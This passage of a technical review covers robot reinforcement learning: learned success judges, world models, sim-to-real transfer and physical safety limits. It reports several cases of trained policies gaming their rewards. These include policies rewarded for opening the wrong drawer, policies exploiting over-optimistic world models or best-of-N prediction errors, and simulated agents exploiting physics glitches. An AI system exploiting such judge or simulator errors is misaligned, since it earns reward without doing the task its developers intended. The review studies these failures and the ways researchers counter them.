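The last row of the table shows their fix. After each simulated attempt, the program resets every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, renders the images again and has Robometer score those. Opening the upper drawer then gets no reward. A cruder rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than a millimetre, ruined training because it treated a harmless side effect of opening a drawer as a failure. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer.

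### Judges in current use

On physical robots, engineers often judge each attempt with a small image network that outputs only success or failure. HIL-SERL, a system in which a person corrects the robot as it learns, uses such a network. Wan and colleagues report that HIL-SERL reaches near-perfect success on precise tasks within a few hours. The person's corrections probably help keep the robot from exploiting the network's mistakes.

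A vision-language model (VLM), a large network that answers questions about images, can also judge success. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, argue that VLMs are better at saying whether a task is finished than at scoring how far along it is. But when one judged from a single image whether a robot had closed a tap, it was right only 42% of the time. When it was also given images of the start and of a finished task for comparison, it was right every time.

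The VLM recognised 100% of true successes when the arm's position was close to the expert's, but only 20% when it differed a lot. Liu and colleagues therefore generate a video of a successful attempt and call the VLM only if some frame of the robot's attempt closely resembles the end of that video. The VLM judges the most similar frame, and attempts with no similar frame get no success reward. Policies trained this way beat those trained with five other VLM-based rewards on all 12 simulated tasks. On three physical tasks, they beat the only rival tested.

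This improves the judge's accuracy, but it could also stop a robot from learning an unexpected strategy. If a robot closes the tap with its elbow, there may be no frame that looks enough like the video. The judge would then reject a real success, and training would discourage the method.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, address a different weakness, which is that networks trained on expert demonstrations give unreliable scores to the clumsy attempts of a robot that is still learning. Their network learns from the robot's own successes and failures to estimate

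p_t = P(success | everything observed up to step t)

The network needs a label only at the end of each attempt. It learns its earlier estimates from later ones, because the best estimate at any step equals the average of the estimates one step later. The robot receives a reward of p_t − 1 at each step, where p_t is the estimated probability of success, so waiting lowers its total reward unless success is certain. As the policy changes, the network is retrained on the robot's new attempts. On physical robots, this method raised overall success rates by 20% to 26% over the starting policies. In unfamiliar conditions, retraining the network gave 15% to 20% more success than leaving it fixed.

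Retraining keeps the estimates up to date with the robot's behaviour, but the network still depends on the final labels. If whoever labels the attempts accepts a hovering claw as a grasp, the network will learn that hovering leads to success, and repeated training will make it more confident.

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) withholds reward when the progress score is doubtful. A network compares the robot's last few frames with clips from one successful demonstration to estimate how far along the task the robot is. The robot earns a reward of 1 only when it reaches a new furthest point and the match is close enough to pass a confidence threshold. When tested on one failed and one successful attempt at folding cloth, the method gave the failure 50% as much reward as the success, while four other progress scores gave it between 82% and 97% as much. Without the confidence threshold,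 the method gave the failure 1.89 times as much reward as the success.

That comparison covers only one pair of attempts, so the tests on physical robots are more useful evidence. After 30 practice attempts, policies trained with this reward picked up an eraser in 17 of 30 tests, compared with 9 for policies trained with a success-or-failure reward. On passing an object from one arm to the other, they succeeded in 14 tests, compared with 5.

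### One verdict or a running score

A verdict at the end of an episode can wrongly reward the robot only once, while a running score can do so at every step. In the cloth-folding comparison, Liu and colleagues removed the VLM's verdict and kept only a score for resembling the expert video. The robot could then earn a high reward on a failed attempt by copying the arm's motion without moving the object.

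However, a single systematic mistake is enough to make a verdict unreliable. Robometer outputs a success probability, which an engineer can turn into a verdict by counting any attempt above 0.6 as finished. In Luo and colleagues' restricted drawer experiment, that rule accepted 73% of true successes and 89% of wrong-drawer failures. It accepted only 1.6% of the other failures, so it would look strict on most of the attempts an engineer might inspect.

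Luo and colleagues also trained policies with Robometer's published recipe, which combines a running progress score with this rule. Wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.1 points, almost the same increase as with a single score at the end. The timing of the reward made little difference to this error because both versions gave high scores to the same wrong result.

Success verdicts have another disadvantage when a trained network gives them. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict either success or progress from videos of whole episodes in three simulated tasks. Policies trained on predicted progress did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true result, but policies trained on predicted success did significantly worse. One likely reason is that a mistaken verdict changes an episode's reward from 0 to 1, while a mistaken progress score may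 be off by only one level out of five. Zhang and colleagues found a large advantage for sparse rewards in assembly, but their success test used exact positions, so that result does not apply to learned judges.

Lee and colleagues also found that more accurate reward networks produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. But the drawer experiment shows that a network with good average accuracy can still miss an important kind of failure. Their own network, RoboReward-8B, gave wrong-drawer attempts and successes the same average score of 0.95, and training with it raised wrong-drawer failures by 11.6 points.

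Wan and colleagues suggest scoring each trained policy again with several judges not used in its training, which should expose a trick that works on only one judge. This check would have missed the wrong drawer if the second judge had been RoboReward-8B, which has the same weakness as the judge used in training. A person watching a sample of the videos would have noticed the error quickly.

### Practising inside a learned video

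Some researchers avoid slow physical practice by training a policy inside a *world model*, a network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions. A second network usually judges whether the generated video shows success. If the video shows a firm grasp where a real object would have slipped, the second network can correctly report that the video shows success even though the same actions would fail on a real robot.

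*WoVR* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning creates an incentive to exploit errors in a world model's predictions instead of making real progress. These errors tend to be towards predicting success, because most training videos show successes. *VLAW* (2026) describes the resulting predictions as over-optimistic, and *WorldGuide* (2026) calls the problem "success bias". For example, a world model trained on hardly any videos of dropped cans may predict that almost any movement near a can ends in a grasp.

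The most direct remedy is to train the world model on some failures. *VLAW* and *WMPO* (2025) both run the policy in the real world and train the world model further on those attempts. *VLAW* also retrains its judge on the real outcomes, because an off-the-shelf VLM was not accurate enough. *HaWMPO* (2026) adds a network that scores how far each stretch of video departs from reality, so that training can account for this alongside the reward. In related work, *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains the video models themselves, and withholds credit when a convincing video does not show the essential part of the task.

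Generated video also makes judging harder. Wan and colleagues cite a test in which a judge was eight percentage points less accurate on a world model's videos than on recordings of the same tasks. They also list two systems that evaluate policies inside world models, but nobody had measured the judge's errors on generated video.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measures what happens when a robot selects actions using imperfect predictions. A vision-language-action model proposes several short sequences of actions, a program predicts where each would lead, and the robot carries out the one with the best predicted safety and progress. In one example, as the number of proposals rose from 5 to 50, the predicted score of the chosen actions kept rising, while their score in an accurate simulator fell. More proposals make it more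 likely that the program will badly overrate the outcome of at least one. The policy never changed, so the robot exploited the error without being trained to do so.

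## Do the strategies work on physical robots?

Some strategies work on physical robots. In tests by Yin and colleagues, a physical arm inserted a peg in 85% of attempts but a drawer in 15%. The simulated policies behind these results had succeeded 95% of the time with the peg and 90% with the drawer. Strategies that tap, drop or flip a part are the most vulnerable to errors in how a simulator models contact.

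### Why contact depends so much on the simulator

Suppose a gripper knocks a small part across a table, and the part leaves the fingertip at 0.5 metres per second. It slides a distance of

v² / (2μg)

where v is its starting speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity. With μ = 0.3 the part slides 4.2 cm, and with μ = 0.2 it slides 6.4 cm. If the simulator uses the first value and the real table has the second, the part stops 2 cm from where the policy needs it.

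Now suppose the gripper squeezes the same part with a force of 20 newtons. Friction at the two fingertips can support 12 newtons in the first case and 8 in the second. A 100-gram part weighs about 1 newton, so it stays in the gripper either way. Friction also changes over a robot's life as its finger pads wear smooth or pick up dust, and a firm grip still holds the part despite those changes.

Timing is another source of error. Yin and colleagues' peg-catching policies send a new command ten times a second, and a falling peg drops about 5 cm in a tenth of a second. On the physical robot, the cameras and computers added roughly 40 milliseconds of delay. When the researchers raised the network's computing time to 60 milliseconds, the arm's movements became jittery and its performance fell substantially.

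Simulators also calculate contact in small time steps. Yin and colleagues used 120 steps a second, so a fingertip moving at 0.5 metres per second travels about 4 mm between calculations.

Errors like these can make physically impossible strategies work in simulation. Baker and colleagues saw clear examples in 2019 when they trained simulated figures, not robots, to play hide-and-seek. Dharna and colleagues recount that the hiders found an angle at which they could push a ramp into a corner and out through the wall, though a real wall would have stopped it. The seekers rode on boxes because the simulator let players apply a force to themselves even when they were off the ground, whereas a real rider would have needed something to push against.

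Yin and colleagues guarded against similar problems with their arm. They made the simulated gripper's joints move together, because if the joints could move separately, the fingers became springy and a policy could use bending that isn't possible on the real gripper. They also halved the range of the simulated wrist joints, because a policy might otherwise learn extreme rotations that could push the real arm to its joint limits and trigger a safety stop.

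Catching a falling peg is different because it doesn't break any law of physics, and a real arm with good enough timing could do it. Yin and colleagues found that both this strategy and turning a peg by pushing it against the back of the hole were prone to failure on hardware. They don't give separate success rates for the two.

### Results from simulation-trained policies

In an early test from their 2017 study of hindsight experience replay, Andrychowicz and colleagues ran a policy that had learned to pick up and move a box in simulation on a physical Fetch arm. A separate network estimated the box's position from camera images. The arm succeeded in two trials out of five. The policy had trained with exact positions, so it coped poorly with small errors in the estimate. After the researchers retrained it with random errors of about 1 cm, it succeeded in all five.

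Five trials per policy is a very small sample. If retraining had made no difference, seven successes in ten trials would still split five to two in favor of the retrained policy about one time in twelve. The researchers tested only the pick-and-place policy on a physical robot, so the mixture of pushing and rolling that their other policy learned was shown only in simulation.

In the 2021 Real Robot Challenge, teams had remote access to physical three-fingered robots, which had to move a cube through a series of ten target positions. Wang and colleagues trained policies in simulation with a sparse reward for the cube's horizontal position and a dense one for its height. Separate training runs produced different strategies. Some policies pushed the cube along the floor, some cradled it between the robot's three forearms, and some pinched it between two fingertips and supported it with the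 third.

The table gives the position error added up over an episode and averaged over ten episodes. Lower is better.

| Strategy | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 20,399 | 22,137 |
| Cradling | 6,349 | 14,207 |
| Pinching | 6,198 | 11,489 |

Cradling and pinching had almost the same error in simulation, but on the physical robot the error more than doubled for cradling and rose by 85% for pinching. Scores varied widely between episodes, so pinching was probably, but not certainly, more accurate on hardware. Pushing hardly got worse, but its error was already large in simulation because Wang and colleagues had trained that policy as a simple baseline that ignored the target's height.

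The real cube slipped out of the fingers more easily than the simulated one. Sometimes a policy also got stuck with a fingertip pressing the cube against the wall. To deal with this, the researchers made the robot move randomly for seven steps whenever the cube had not reached the target's horizontal position for 50 steps. The pinching policy won that phase of the challenge, ahead of entries that used more traditional control.

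Vision-language-action models (VLAs) face the additional problem that real camera images look different from simulated ones. Li and colleagues tested their SimpleVLA-RL models on two physical arms after training them entirely in simulation. They ran 50 trials of each of four tasks, on uncluttered tables with backgrounds the models had not seen. Reinforcement learning raised the average success rate from 17.5% to 38.5%. RDT, a VLA trained only on demonstrations, averaged 23.5%.

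The gains were uneven. Success at stacking bowls rose from 38% to 70%, and at ringing a bell from 30% to 60%. Picking up a bottle, which falls over if the arm is slightly misaligned, rose from 0% to 14%. Placing an empty cup rose from 2% to 10%, although the model had reached 94.2% on that task in simulation. (These figures come from the table of results in the 2025 version. The text beside it names a different task in place of the cup and gives slightly different numbers for the bowls and the bottle.)

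The four tasks included none of the three in which a model had learned to push, so these results don't show whether pushcut works on a physical robot.

### The peg, the table leg and the drawer

Transfer to a physical robot varied widely within Yin and colleagues' study. Their original policies receive the exact position of every object, which a physical robot doesn't have. The researchers therefore trained a second network for each task to imitate the original policy from camera images, using 80,000 simulated episodes. They then ran these networks on a physical arm without further training.

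| Task | Original policy, simulation | Camera policy, simulation | Camera policy, physical arm | Physical arm, first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 95% | 55% | 85% | 22% |
| Screw in a table leg | 94% | 44% | 56% | 44% |
| Insert a drawer | 90% | 84% | 15% | 6% |

The physical results come from 41 attempts with the peg, 55 with the leg and 52 with the drawer. A policy that imitated 100 demonstrations on the real robot succeeded about 2% of the time on each task.

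The peg and leg policies did better on the real robot than in simulation, probably partly because of how the researchers counted failures. The physical arm could keep trying, and an attempt failed only if a person had to step in. If the arm stayed still for two seconds, a separate program opened the gripper to free it, and this didn't count as a failure. Of the 35 successful peg insertions, 26 needed at least one retry.

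Retrying is one of the strategies the robot learned, and it seems to transfer well to hardware. A robot that can pick up a dropped peg and start again doesn't need each movement to match the simulation. Zhou and Held's policy could also correct itself partway through an attempt, and their physical arm lifted the tilted box in the bin 78% of the time.

The drawer policy used a more unusual strategy, flipping the drawer instead of grasping it. Yin and colleagues report that small errors in controlling the arm could spoil the flip. This doesn't prove that flipping caused the drawer policy's low score, because the tasks differ in other ways too. But the camera policy scored 84% in simulation, which suggests that poor vision was not the main problem.

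The researchers also adapted the workspace. They covered the table with a soft silicone mat, which made objects easier to flip and turn, and fixed the hole and the tabletop in place. For the drawer, they added a bracket behind the cabinet and raised the work surface to the level of the opening. Zhang and colleagues have so far tested their assembly strategies only in simulation.

### Preparing a policy for an inaccurate simulator

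A common remedy is *domain randomisation*, or training in many slightly different simulations. Yin and colleagues, for example, varied the part's mass from 20 to 200 grams, along with friction, motor delay and the arm's controller settings. A strategy that works at only one level of friction fails in many of these simulations, so training favours strategies that work despite the variation.

Wang and colleagues measured how much randomising the simulation helps, using three training runs with different random seeds. Without randomisation, the average error on the physical robots was 11,864. It fell to 8,162 when they trained the policies normally and then randomised the simulation for a final stage. Randomising from the beginning raised the error to 15,936, because the robot never learned the task as well. Performance in simulation was also a poor guide to which policy to choose. Before the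 final stage, the run with the best simulated score came second on the physical robots.

Yin and colleagues had the same difficulty with the friction in their arm's joints. They moved the real joints through test patterns and adjusted the simulated friction, inertia and delay to match. This cut the typical error in joint angle from about 7 degrees to under 2. But policies trained with these realistic joints from the start explored poorly and often failed to learn, so they trained with frictionless joints first and gradually introduced the realistic values once the policy was succeeding.

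Both teams got better results by starting with an easier simulation. However, a robot may settle on its strategy there, and later training then has to make that strategy work under harder conditions. If the strategy depends on frictionless joints, small adjustments may not be enough. Yin and colleagues partly address this by keeping the policy that best tolerates random errors, and they found that results on this test matched real performance well.

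Increasing the camera policy's training data from 10,000 to 80,000 episodes made little difference to its success rate in simulation but significantly improved its performance on the real arm.

### Training on the physical robot

A policy trained only on physical robots can't learn to exploit a simulator's errors. Kalashnikov and colleagues trained a grasping policy this way in 2018, using seven arms that collected grasps over several weeks. Scoring was mostly automatic. After an attempt, the arm dropped whatever it was holding, and a program checked the camera images for a change in the scene.

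These arms learned nudging, probing and regrasping on physical hardware, so all three strategies worked there. The strategies were not a complete surprise. The researchers had let the policy open and close the gripper at any point in an attempt, and they described regrasping an object, or moving it before grasping it, as possible parts of the task.

Later systems need far less time. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them, HIL-SERL. Training usually starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a person can take over with a hand-held controller when the robot goes wrong. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations and half from the robot's later experience, including the corrections.

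After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the policies reached near-perfect success on almost all of the tasks, which included assembling a computer motherboard and fitting a timing belt with two arms. They succeeded about twice as often as policies trained only to imitate the same amount of human data, and worked 1.8 times as fast. Comparing these results with those of the seven grasping arms needs some care, because the arms had to handle objects they had never seen, while HIL-SERL learns one task at a time.

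One HIL-SERL policy uses a whip to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower. Luo and colleagues say that such a movement is very difficult to specify by hand. But the researchers chose the whip, and the robot had to learn how to swing it, so under this report's definition the result is more a difficult skill than an unexpected strategy.

The human corrections probably reduce the number of unexpected strategies. A robot about to drop a peg as part of a strategy looks just like one about to drop it by mistake, so an attentive operator would take over in both cases. Newer systems follow human methods more closely. *ReF-HIL* (2026) shapes the critic, the network that predicts returns, around actions close to those a person chose. It starts from 20 demonstrations per task on a physical arm and measures how much human help the robot needs as well as how often it succeeds. *Semantics-to-Contact*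 (2026) lists several related systems, including one that requests human help when the policy is uncertain and others that use human corrections to improve VLAs.

A strategy learned on physical hardware can still depend on the particular setup used in training. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2002 case in which Bird and Layzell used evolutionary search to design an electronic circuit from real components instead of in simulation. The circuit was supposed to generate a steady signal at 25,000 cycles a second. Instead, the search produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough over the two-millisecond test to earn a high score. A robot arm could similarly come to depend on a sloping table or a worn finger pad.

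### Speed, force and damage

A simulated arm can slam into a table thousands of times without damage, but a physical arm can break its gripper, the part or the table. A reward for finishing quickly increases this risk by favoring fast movements.

In *Learning Loco-Manipulation From SMPC Demonstrations With Sparse Offline-to-Online RL*, Schuck, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with larger robots. They trained Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, and G1, a humanoid, to move heavy or bulky objects while walking. They write that policies trained on sparse objectives "push the physical limits of the platform".

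Their reward is −1 at every step until the task is complete, and the episode ends if the robot crashes, which means that its body tilts too far or leaves a set range of heights. Without a further penalty, falling over immediately would be a good way to avoid losing any more reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a robot that never finishes has a return of

−1 / (1 − 0.99) = −100

so the researchers set the penalty for a crash at −200. This makes certain failure better than a certain crash, but it doesn't rule out taking risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful method takes 90 steps and never crashes, while a hasty one takes 40 steps and sometimes crashes at step 20. Their returns are about −60 for the careful method, −33 for the hasty one when it works and −182 when it crashes. The hasty method has the higher average return until it crashes in about 18% of attempts. Few owners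 of an expensive robot would accept that trade.

Schuck and colleagues therefore also limit what the policy can command. It outputs changes to the robot's target speed and arm position, and the program caps speed and acceleration. A separate controller, trained beforehand and frozen, keeps the robot balanced. The trained policies still finished faster than the planning program that had supplied their demonstrations, in some tasks by more than half.

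On the real Spot, the policies succeeded in nine of ten attempts at pushing a box, all ten at standing a 14-kilogram tyre upright, and eight of ten at rolling it. Eight successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. A motion-capture system tracked the robot and the objects, so the policies did not have to find them in camera images.

The planning program, rather than a trained policy, produced one strategy that the researchers judged unsafe for a real robot. While they were adjusting the planner, the simulated Spot began to push the tyre with its body. They added a penalty for that kind of contact before using the planner's demonstrations. Schuck and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not expected to find strategies that differ fundamentally from the demonstrations, so the trained policy was then likely to stay close to safer methods.

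Limits on force work in a similar way to limits on speed. Many robot arms behave like a spring stretched between the gripper's current position and its target position:

force = stiffness × distance to target

If the spring has a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, keeping the target within 1 cm of the gripper limits its pull to 10 newtons, whatever the policy outputs. HIL-SERL uses this kind of limit for tasks with contact, and so do Yin and colleagues. For fast tasks such as the whip, HIL-SERL's policy commands forces directly.

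Safety limits can interfere with learning. Yin and colleagues found that cutting off high torques during training harmed the policy, so they applied torque limits only on the real robot. The policy can therefore reach a limit on the robot that it never encountered in training. Zhang and colleagues ended any simulated episode that exceeded the arm's limits, which should avoid this mismatch. Yin and colleagues did limit the size of movements during training, but they reduced it gradually in the last stage. By the end, the largest sideways movement was half its original size and the largest vertical one a tenth, which stopped the gripper from pressing down too hard.

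Penalties for effort discourage rough movement but don't set a maximum, and they may not cover what causes damage. Yin and colleagues' penalties don't cover force. In their simulation the hole and the tabletop can't move, so the arm can press hard on them with little penalty. On the real robot, it sometimes pushed hard enough to risk damaging the fixtures. The researchers excluded attempts that knocked a fixture loose when they calculated success rates, so the 85% for the peg and 56% for the leg don't count that damage as failure.

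Even a strict force limit protects only against the damage its designer anticipated. Ten newtons won't hurt a steel peg but can bend a thin connector pin. A limit also doesn't make the policy reliable outside its training conditions. A policy trained on parts weighing 20 to 200 grams may well manage one of 300 grams, but the only way to find out is to test it.
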